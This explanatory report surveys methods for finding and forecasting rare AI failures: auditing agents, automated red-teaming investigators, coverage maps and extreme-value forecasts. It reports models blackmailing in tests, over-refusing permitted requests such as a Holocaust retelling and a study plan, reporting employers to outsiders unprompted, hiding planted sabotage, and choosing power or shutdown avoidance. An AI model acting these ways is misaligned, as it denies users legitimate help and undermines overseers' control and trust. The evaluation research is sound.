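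Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can be risky because the model stops failing the test while most of the problem remains. In an example from their own products, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

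The quality of the answers in the training data mattered more than the choice of situation, so being further from the test does not by itself make data work better. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the same kind of data left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than no extra training.

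Varying the training data also helped. The team took existing training conversations about harmful requests and added tools that the model didn't need, along with more varied background instructions. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved slightly faster on the dilemmas, even though the changes had nothing to do with blackmail.

These experiments used Anthropic's own models and audits, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested. The audits also cover a finite list of situations, so they can show that one fix generalizes more widely than another, but not how many failures a fix leaves in place.

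### When a fix reaches cases nobody found

Fixing a known failure is most likely to fix unknown ones when they share a cause and the training examples make that cause clear. Suppose a tester catches the chatbot recommending that garlic oil be kept in a cupboard. If the developer adds a training example that just says to use the fridge, the advice about chillies in oil or home-canned beans might stay as bad as before. An example that explains that the bacterium thrives without air in low-acid foods is more likely to correct all three. Neither example would help the Polish beekeeper, whose script fails for an unrelated reason.

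The model's earlier training also matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how they should behave before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. The same fix may therefore carry over to other cases in one model but not in another, just as reward models that fitted the same food comparisons gave different results for garlic oil.

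Fixing rare failures must also not make the model worse on ordinary cases. Kaushik and colleagues saw the largest drops in performance when they trained only on questions that had fooled the model. On SNLI, the test closest to their model's original training, Kazoom and colleagues reached 90.5% when they trained on failures alone and 92.6% when they mixed in original examples. A developer who trains on rare cases without such a mixture may make the model worse on common ones, which affect many more users.

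To check whether a fix carries over to new cases, a developer needs failures that were not used in training. New examples from the same testers are a weak check, because people tend to reuse the same ideas. Failures that another group found in a different way are better. The Redwood researchers' own attacks served as this kind of check, and the players and interns in *Beat the Machine* also found different weaknesses in the same program. A company with few known failures has to choose which to train on and which to keep for testing, since it can't use a case as an independent test after training on it.

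A fix that passes such a check still covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to look for. A year after the blackmail cases became known, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four more failures in leading models that act as agents in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

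## Tests of automated and targeted search for uncovered cases

Human testers can read only a limited number of examples, and they test only the cases they think of. Programs can sort through millions of examples or write thousands of new test requests in a day, but a person still has to specify where to search or what counts as a failure.

### Hidden groups in labelled data

A single label often covers several kinds of case. Suppose 2% of the cases in a test belong to one kind, and a model gets half of them wrong. Those errors add only one percentage point to its overall error rate, so the result may still look excellent. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

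Their most striking example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. In the test set, 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung already showed a drain. Overall, the model had an 87% chance of scoring a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random X-ray without one. The figure was 94% for patients with a drain and 77% for patients without a drain. The model therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

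A radiologist discovered this by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. This method works only if the reviewer recognises the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few mistakes for a pattern to appear.

Experts can also list the groups in advance and label the test cases by group. In one such test, a model found 98.1% of all hip fractures, but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of those that were hard to see. The list includes only the groups the experts thought of, and a new treatment or disease can make it out of date.

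To find groups automatically, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard program to cluster images by the numbers the model computes just before its final output. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Someone who looked at a few images from each cluster would probably notice the difference.

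The same method failed on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The model recognised images with metal implants far more reliably than images with worn joints, but both clusters contained similar shares of each. The original labels also contributed to the failure, because they marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. Clustering can't correct wrong labels, and it couldn't reveal the danger of garlic oil if every rater had missed it.

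Many newer methods also cluster a model's internal numbers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this approach can miss failures, because training encourages a model to filter out differences that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as scanner settings. The internal numbers may then hardly reflect those settings, even if the settings still cause errors.

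A developer who finds a group can train the model to do better on it. Some methods minimise the error on the worst group instead of the average error, but they require a group label for each example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) therefore treats finding the groups as a separate step, for hospitals whose records don't contain the relevant details.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of case, and a program sorts the test data into 1,000 groups of 50. About 25 groups will have an error rate of 20% or more by chance alone. A developer can rule these out by testing the suspicious groups on new examples, where an error rate that was high by chance will usually drop.

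Chatbot developers could use the same approach to look for kinds of request on which a reward model often disagrees with experts. But the approach can find only groups that are in the data. The NVIDIA collection, for example, has no Polish coding prompts, so searching it could not reveal a high error rate on them.

### Choosing which examples people should label

Companies have far more unlabelled examples than they can pay people to judge. A program can select the examples on which the model's confidence is lowest, those on which several models give different answers, or those least like the existing data.

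The three reward models in the earlier food example show how these rules differ. All three fit the labelled comparisons equally well, but they gave the correct advice about garlic oil different chances of winning:

- Model C, which cared equally about safety and sources, gave it 50%. Selection by uncertainty would pick this comparison immediately.
- Model B, which cared only about sources, gave it 12%. It was therefore 88% sure of the wrong answer, and selection by uncertainty would pass over the comparison in favour of closer calls.
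- Model A, which cared only about safety, gave it 88%. Selection by disagreement would pick this comparison only if the developer had models of different kinds, such as A and B.

Selection by distance might also miss the question about garlic oil, because it looks much like other questions about storing food. It would be more likely to pick the beekeeper's request for a Bash script in Polish.

Selection by uncertainty assumes that a model's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Confidence can be reliable on average but badly wrong for one kind of case. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a model trained to tell cats from dogs. If all the dogs in the training photographs are black and none of the cats are, colour separates the two perfectly. The model will then be confident that a white dog is a cat, so asking people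 about its least certain answers won't reveal the mistake.

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search for such confident errors. It covers only items that the model has confidently placed in a chosen category, such as "cat". A program first sorts these items into groups with similar features and confidence. It then repeatedly selects a group and draws one item from it, and a person supplies the true label.

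This is a version of what mathematicians call the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. The program wants to keep drawing from groups that have produced errors, but it also needs to try groups it knows little about. It starts with one item from each group. After that, it draws from the group with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 × ln N / n)

where N is the total number of labels so far and n is the number from that group. An error earns a reward of 1, minus a charge for the cost of the label.

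Suppose labels are free and a person has labelled 100 items. One group has produced 8 errors in 20 labels, and another has produced 1 error in 5. The first group scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, and the second scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56. The program therefore draws next from the second group, even though it has had a lower error rate so far, because five labels are too few to estimate its error rate well. The full method also gives less weight to old results from a group as that group's items run out.

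The researchers tested this method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs with the colour bias described above, and on three collections of text. People could label up to a fifth of the confident predictions. On the photographs, the method earned more total reward than picking items at random, picking the least certain ones, or using either of two rules that picked items far from the training data. Those two rules had access to the training data, while the new method did not. The method picked often from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and much less often from white cats, which the model had already learned to recognise.

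The test conditions favoured the method. In most of the tests, Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the blind spots by removing whole groups from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. In the remaining test, they trained a model on reviews of electronics and tried it on reviews of books. The method assumes that errors occur in clusters and that the available features can tell those clusters apart. If either assumption fails, it may do no better than random search. It also needs a person who knows the right answer, which is easy when the input shows a white dog but harder when it concerns garlic oil.

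### Testing written rules with difficult requests

Disagreement between models can also reveal gaps in the rules that developers write for them. In the stress test of written rules mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had three language models write requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair. In one request, a user needs a paragraph with no caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its costs. In some versions of each request, the user already leaned towards one of the two values.

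Twelve models then answered the requests. For each value, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, described seven possible strategies, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). An automatic step matched each answer to one of these strategies. The researchers measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taking the larger of the figures for the two values. If six models score 1 and six score 5, the standard deviation is about 2, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5.

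The three AI judges found, by majority vote, that all five OpenAI models broke the company's specification on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. This suggests that disagreement can point to faults in the rules.

Some of these requests exposed a conflict in the specification, which told models to assume that users mean well but also to avoid giving dangerous information. A model may be unable to follow both rules when a request could come from either a researcher or an attacker. Other requests exposed a gap in the rules. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others just refused, but the judges accepted all the answers because the rules didn't distinguish between them.

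Searching only for disagreement between models misses faults that they all share. For example, the OpenAI models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the specification, which told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Their reading is disputable because the specification also asked for factual accuracy.

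The judges were another source of error. One flagged 48% of 5,000 answers as problematic, while the other two flagged about 36% each. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a model refused to help a user retell, in modern slang and emojis, a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust. One judge found that the refusal was in the user's interest, and another found that the user was entitled to rewrite family material. Such a disagreement may show that a rule is unclear even when nothing is wrong with the model's answer.

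The search also produced few truly hazardous requests in biology and chemistry, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write about dangerous topics in these areas. It did produce harmless requests that models wrongly refused, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology.

### AI models that audit other models

Unlike the stress test, which sent each model a single message, an auditing agent holds a conversation with the model under test and adapts to its replies. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. A person first writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. The auditor, a language model, then plans a scenario, writes the tested model's background instructions, sends it messages as the user, and invents tools and the results they return. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back several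 steps and try something else. A third model scores the finished transcript for problems such as deception and flattery, and people read the transcripts with the worst scores.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. Models sometimes reported their employers' wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. In these scenarios, a model had a routine job, such as summarising documents, and came across the evidence by chance. In further tests that varied the details, models reported wrongdoing more often when they were given more freedom to act or when the company's leaders were involved.

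Some models also reported companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Testers working from a written rule against covering up crimes would have been unlikely to check for this. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following familiar story patterns instead of weighing the harm.

A version of Petri released in January 2026 added 70 instructions, for a total of 181. Two auditors each ran all 181, so every tested model took part in 362 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), most of the work of writing good instructions is brainstorming situations, drawing on real incidents, other research and colleagues. Petri can work out details of a scenario that nobody has thought through, but its choice of scenarios still depends on what people imagine.

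The researchers made the scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests. They placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Unexpectedly, some models then failed to notice the opportunities at all, so their good scores didn't show how they would have behaved if they had noticed them.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures one behaviour in depth. A researcher describes the behaviour, and one model works out what it involves. Models then write many scenarios that might elicit it, act them out with the tested model, and score the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The first release covered 16 models and four behaviours, including sabotage on instruction and encouraging users' delusions.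 Each model had three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour, which makes 19,200 conversations across all models and behaviours.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains auditing models to find prompts that produce a given behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) begin by collecting ordinary prompts and a model's answers to them. They then train a second model, the investigator, to guess the prompt from the answer. The investigator writes several prompts for each target answer, and further training favours those that make the first model more likely to give that answer. For behaviours that don't have an exact wording, a judge model compares the answer with a written description of the behaviour.

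An investigator trained in this way tends to reuse one strategy. To make a model write "over the lazy dog", for example, it may tell the model to repeat the phrase. Li and colleagues therefore run further rounds of training that penalise prompts similar to those from earlier rounds. This produces different prompts, such as "The quick brown fox jumps". Against a small version of Llama 3.1, the investigators succeeded on every item in a subset of a standard list of harmful behaviours, and their success rate was 85% when the aim was to produce false statements.

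Rare behaviours are harder to search for, because an investigator that never sees one can't tell which prompts make it more likely. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk from Transluce, describes a way around this. In simplified form, a separate model writes an example of the bad answer, and the researchers calculate how likely the tested model is to write it. If a new prompt raises that chance from one in ten million to one in a million, the investigator gets credit even though the answer has never appeared. The model could also behave badly in other words, so the figure is a lower limit on the chance that the prompt elicits the behaviour. The calculation requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders have only for some models.

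Transluce's *WeirdChat* (July 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour that automated methods had found in leading models with downloadable weights. The behaviours range from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm.

### How much auditing agents miss

No one has a complete list of a real model's faults, so researchers test auditors on models with planted faults. An agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* holds hundreds of conversations at once, and it uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

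Bloom distinguished nine of ten models with planted quirks from ordinary versions of the same models. The exception was a model with a planted habit of self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. But Bloom's task was easier because the researchers specified which behaviour to look for.

Results also depend on which model conducts the conversations. For one planted quirk, growing peppiness, the average scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, compared with about 6 points when other models did. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was nearly absent.

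In another experiment, Anthropic audited three models that were secretly trying to sabotage its work, along with some harmless ones. The auditing agent found only one of the three saboteurs. A person who also read some of the transcripts caught the other two, and was more than 97% sure that the saboteurs were guilty. The person had some suspicions about the harmless models too, but thought each was more likely innocent than not.

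*AuditBench* (2026) allows larger tests, with 56 models that have hidden behaviours they don't disclose when asked. The researchers ran their agent 16 times on each combination of model and tools, because a single run is an unreliable measure of what an agent can find.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and an auditor may have read about similar ones. A score of seven out of ten therefore doesn't mean that an agent will find 70% of the faults in a new model.

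False alarms can come from the scenarios or from the judges. Another of Anthropic's agents builds tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge's ranking of the transcripts had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's earlier mistakes, which probably helped it.

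Human checks of automated judges are often small. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked ten audits for each of three judges. Even if a judge gets all ten random cases right, its error rate could still be as high as 26%. The person also made mistakes, in one disagreement ignoring certain file changes that the written definition clearly included.

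### Coverage-driven testing

Auditing agents don't show which situations remain untested. Engineers who check electronic systems and driverless cars often keep track of this explicitly. They list the features that might matter, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, and the possible values of each. A program generates test scenarios and records which combinations it has tried and how many failed. Engineers then direct more tests at untested combinations and those that caused trouble, and add features when a failure reveals one they had left out.

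The number of combinations grows very quickly as features are added. Ten features with five values each give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. But many failures may depend on only one or two features. There are 45 ways to choose two features from ten, and each choice has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. Each scenario covers 45 of these pairs, so in principle as few as 25 scenarios might cover them all. In practice the number is somewhat higher, but even random scenarios cover every pair quickly.

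| Values that must occur together | Possible combinations | Share still untested after 200 random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 20% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 73% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 99.998% |

The first row corresponds to less than one missing pair on average. But a failure that requires a particular combination of four values would probably go undetected. Testing a combination also doesn't guarantee that it is safe, because the failure may occur in only some of the scenarios that contain it.

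A map of this kind would have exposed the gap in the NVIDIA data, because a table of languages against types of task would have had an empty cell for Polish coding requests. It could still miss the garlic oil problem. A map with features for topic, language and length of conversation could be full without containing a single question about low-acid food stored without air. The engineers would have to list that feature first, and anyone who knew to list it would already know about the danger.

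The chief technology officer of Foretellix, a company that makes testing tools for driverless cars, proposes using such maps to train and test AI models. The features might include the model's role and the kind of temptation it faces. In one invented example, tests of an AI chief executive tempted by profit have reached only 23% of their target, while tests of an assistant tempted to preserve itself have reached 100%, so a developer would see that the first case needs more scenarios.

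The proposal is an argument by analogy, as its author says, and no results yet show that it finds more failures in chatbots than other methods do. Language also has no obvious list of features, whereas an engineer testing a driving system can at least start with roads and weather. The author expects the method to work better against accidents than against attackers. Long tasks are another unsolved problem, because a simulated business that runs for months can reach far more situations than anyone can map.

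### From a failure to its frequency

One confirmed transcript proves that a failure exists. A developer can study and fix the failure without knowing how common it is, and one transcript of a very serious failure may justify delaying a release. But the rate at which a search finds failures does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use, because a good search deliberately avoids ordinary cases.

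Suppose an auditing agent designs conversations to get a chatbot to encourage a delusion, and the chatbot does so in 30% of them. If one real conversation in a million resembles the agent's scenarios, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day will encourage a delusion about 30 times a day. If one in a thousand does, the chatbot will do so about 30,000 times a day. The audit would give the same result in both cases. Anthropic advises people to use Petri's scores to compare models and not as absolute rates, because the scores depend on how many of the instructions could bring out a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

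A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret too. The rule of three applies only if the test cases are a random sample of real use. An agent's 362 conversations are not a random sample, so finding no failures in them doesn't show that the failure rate is below 3/362, or 0.8%. The agent may have tried much harder situations than users will, or it may never have tried anything like the one that causes the failure.

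## Forecasts of rare failures from small tests

When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, that single answer doesn't show how likely it was to comply. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measure how likely a model is to fail on each test prompt, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. The rule of three only gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures, while their method tries to predict how likely the model is to fail on the worst prompts in deployment.

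### From close calls to a forecast

The method needs to know each test prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single answer to that prompt is bad. Repeated sampling is an inefficient way to estimate p, because if p is one in a million, it takes millions of attempts per prompt.

Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely the model was to write one specific bad answer, a shortcut Transluce also uses in its search for rare behaviours. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This requires the model to process the text only once. The result is a lower limit on how likely the model is to give that answer in any wording.

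The next step converts each p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. The two logarithms map probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so a forecast made with these scores can't produce a probability below 0 or above 1.

The researchers then look only at the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, roughly one prompt in 1,000 is as risky as the top one, one in 500 is as risky as the runner-up, and so on. They plot the logarithm of this share against the score and fit a straight line:

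ln(share of prompts that score above s) = a × s + b

Setting the share of prompts that score above s to 1/n and solving for s gives s = −(ln n + b)/a, the forecast of the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The formula p = e^(−e^(−s)) converts this score back to a probability.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Between these two thresholds, prompts become ten times rarer and −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two-thirds of its earlier value. If the scores follow a straight line, −ln p falls to two-thirds of its value again each time prompts become another ten times rarer.

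| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Elicitation probability p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

If the testers had sampled one answer to each of their 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no bad answers. According to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces the bad answer about once in every 60 attempts.

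The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the plot becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose this type by analogy with language model training, in which errors shrink in a regular way as training continues. Picking the riskiest of n prompts is a little like a search with n steps. The analogy is loose, so the case for the line depends mainly on whether its forecasts are accurate.

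### Three measures of risk

The same line can answer several questions about a deployment with n prompts:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts, max(p₁, …, pₙ). In the example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.7%.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, or P(p > τ). With a threshold of 10%, the line in the example gives about one prompt in 2.6 million.
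- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every prompt once, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high when the other two are low. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.001%, and no prompt comes near a threshold of 10%. But the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. A developer who fears that attackers will find one prompt that works and reuse it would care most about worst-query risk. Aggregate risk is more informative about harm from ordinary use.

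### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on each of 19 topics. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

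The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

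Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. The baseline depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which are a poor guide to the riskiest ones.

These results are based on the probability of specific words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as bad if it contained a key piece of information. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The error may be smaller partly because 100 answers are too few to measure probabilities far below 1%, which leaves less room for large errors.

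Jones and colleagues also tested a case without attackers. They gave a model 100,000 background instructions, such as a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. For questions where no test instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, the method was off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. The method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer mainly needs a forecast.

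None of the experiments reached the scale of a real deployment. The largest used 500,000 prompts, which the researchers drew repeatedly from the same 100,000. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 prompts to 100 million conversations a day would mean extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, but the experiments covered at most three. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so the experiments tested the method at larger scales but not under distribution shift.

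### Rare kinds of prompt that the test lacks

A line fitted to the riskiest test prompts can describe only the kinds of prompt in the test. In the earlier example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusual kind that produces the bad answer half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, which would leave nearly all of the danger in the missing mass. The forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 1.7%, but those prompts would include about ten of the unusual kind, so the true worst-query risk would be 50%.

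Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem. They show that the error in forecasting the highest score has three main parts:

forecast − true highest score ≈ noise + effect of the tail's shape − effect of missing kinds

The noise comes from chance in which prompts end up in the test and which in deployment, and its distribution differs between models only in scale. When a line is fitted to ten scores, the noise tends to push forecasts up. The method treats the top score in a test of 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 event, but the score's true rarity varies from test to test and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater than that on average. This makes the line slightly too steep, which may be one reason why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.

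The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Leaving some kinds of risky prompt out of the test can only make the forecast too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts, using WildChat conversations marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 deployment prompts. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although there were only about eight times as many deployment prompts as test prompts.

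The prompts in the Anthropic experiments were probably more alike than real users' prompts, because one model wrote them from one set of instructions. Real users differ in what they ask and how they ask it, so a small sample of their prompts is more likely to leave out a risky type. However, an offensive first word is a mild failure, and the result doesn't show how far off forecasts of more serious harm would be.

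Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a test can closely resemble deployment overall and still give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose two in every N deployment prompts are of a very risky kind that the test source never produces. As N grows, standard measures of the difference between the two sources, such as KL divergence, shrink towards zero. But the worst of N deployment prompts will usually be one of the risky kind, and its score can be far above the forecast. A developer therefore can't rely on a general check that test prompts look like real ones to show that the forecast is accurate.

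### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no formula can use the first to predict the second. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose forecastability training, which changes the model so that the existing formula works.

One method starts with a large set of prompts and repeatedly splits it at random into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. After each split, it uses the small set to forecast the highest scores in the larger one, compares the forecast with the actual scores, and adjusts the forecasting model to reduce the error.

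A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The standard version of the training therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a prompt's risk score.

In one experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract the password, and about 0.3% were much stronger attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

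For passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error was about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less and correcting the forecasts without changing the model each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

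The advantage of forecastability training was less clear in a second experiment, in which a program had to cross small grids and rare layouts were full of traps. Forecastability training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training.

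The training can push all the risk scores down and closer together, which shrinks the forecast errors along with the differences between prompts. Some of these gains therefore have little to do with a straighter tail. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed this effect from their measure in a harder version of the password game, the standard training no longer improved the forecast. A developer may still welcome the lower risk, but it requires a large change to the model.

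They therefore developed a version that keeps scores close to their original values and limits how much they bunch together. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. After removing the effect of bunching, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2, so most of the improvement did not come from bunching. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of toxic prompts held out of training. For the set in the earlier illustration, the typical error over many random splits fell from 1.5 to 0.64 orders of magnitude.

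Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the answer, so a model could have learned to leak the password a few words later. The researchers sampled 8,064 longer answers from a larger model before and after the standard training. The model leaked the password in 388 answers before the training and in none after it.

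The main limitation is that the developer must already have the rare kinds of prompt, because the large set has to contain them even though the random splits keep them out of the small test set. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models on new passwords and new sets of prompts, but only of the kinds used in training. Their results give no reason to expect that a model trained this way would fail predictably on the beekeeper's request if nobody had collected anything like it. Training also requires scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so it makes most sense for a developer who expects to make many forecasts from small tests.

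### Oversampling likely failures

A developer can also measure a rare failure directly by testing mostly the prompts that are likely to cause it. This distorts the failure rate, but the distortion can be corrected if the developer knows how strongly the test favours each prompt. The method is called importance sampling:

failure rate = average over the test of (real frequency / test frequency) × (1 if the model fails, 0 if not)

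Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks about storing food in oil, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice on a fifth of these. The overall failure rate is one in 50,000, and a test of 1,000 random prompts would most likely find nothing. A developer could instead make half the test prompts about food in oil and choose the rest at random from other topics. The 500 food prompts would produce about 100 failures. Such prompts are 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Dividing the weighted total, 100/5,000, by the 1,000 prompts in the test gives the correct rate of one in 50,000.

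The correction works for failures that the developer knows where to look for. If the chatbot also fails on requests for Polish Bash scripts, which are one in a million, the 500 other prompts will almost certainly include none, and the estimate will leave these failures out. The formula is right on average over a huge number of tests, but nearly every individual test will give too low a figure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with other methods on very small language models. They generated random inputs, such as strings of Spanish words, and used each method to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. They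 then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

The importance sampling methods used the model's internal calculations to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely. A competing method, which didn't need to find any such input, recorded the model's internal state for many inputs, split each state into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. In this way, 65,000 states yield over four billion artificial combinations. The method then counted how many would produce the token.

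Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling can fail completely when the inputs that cause failures are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of that code's probability.

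Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found this weakness in the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

Without this adjustment, the best method depends on which errors matter most. The recombination method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. When Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions about equally, their new method did better than recombination on two of the three models and about as well on the third. But recombination did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. A developer trying to rule out a catastrophe might therefore reasonably prefer recombination.

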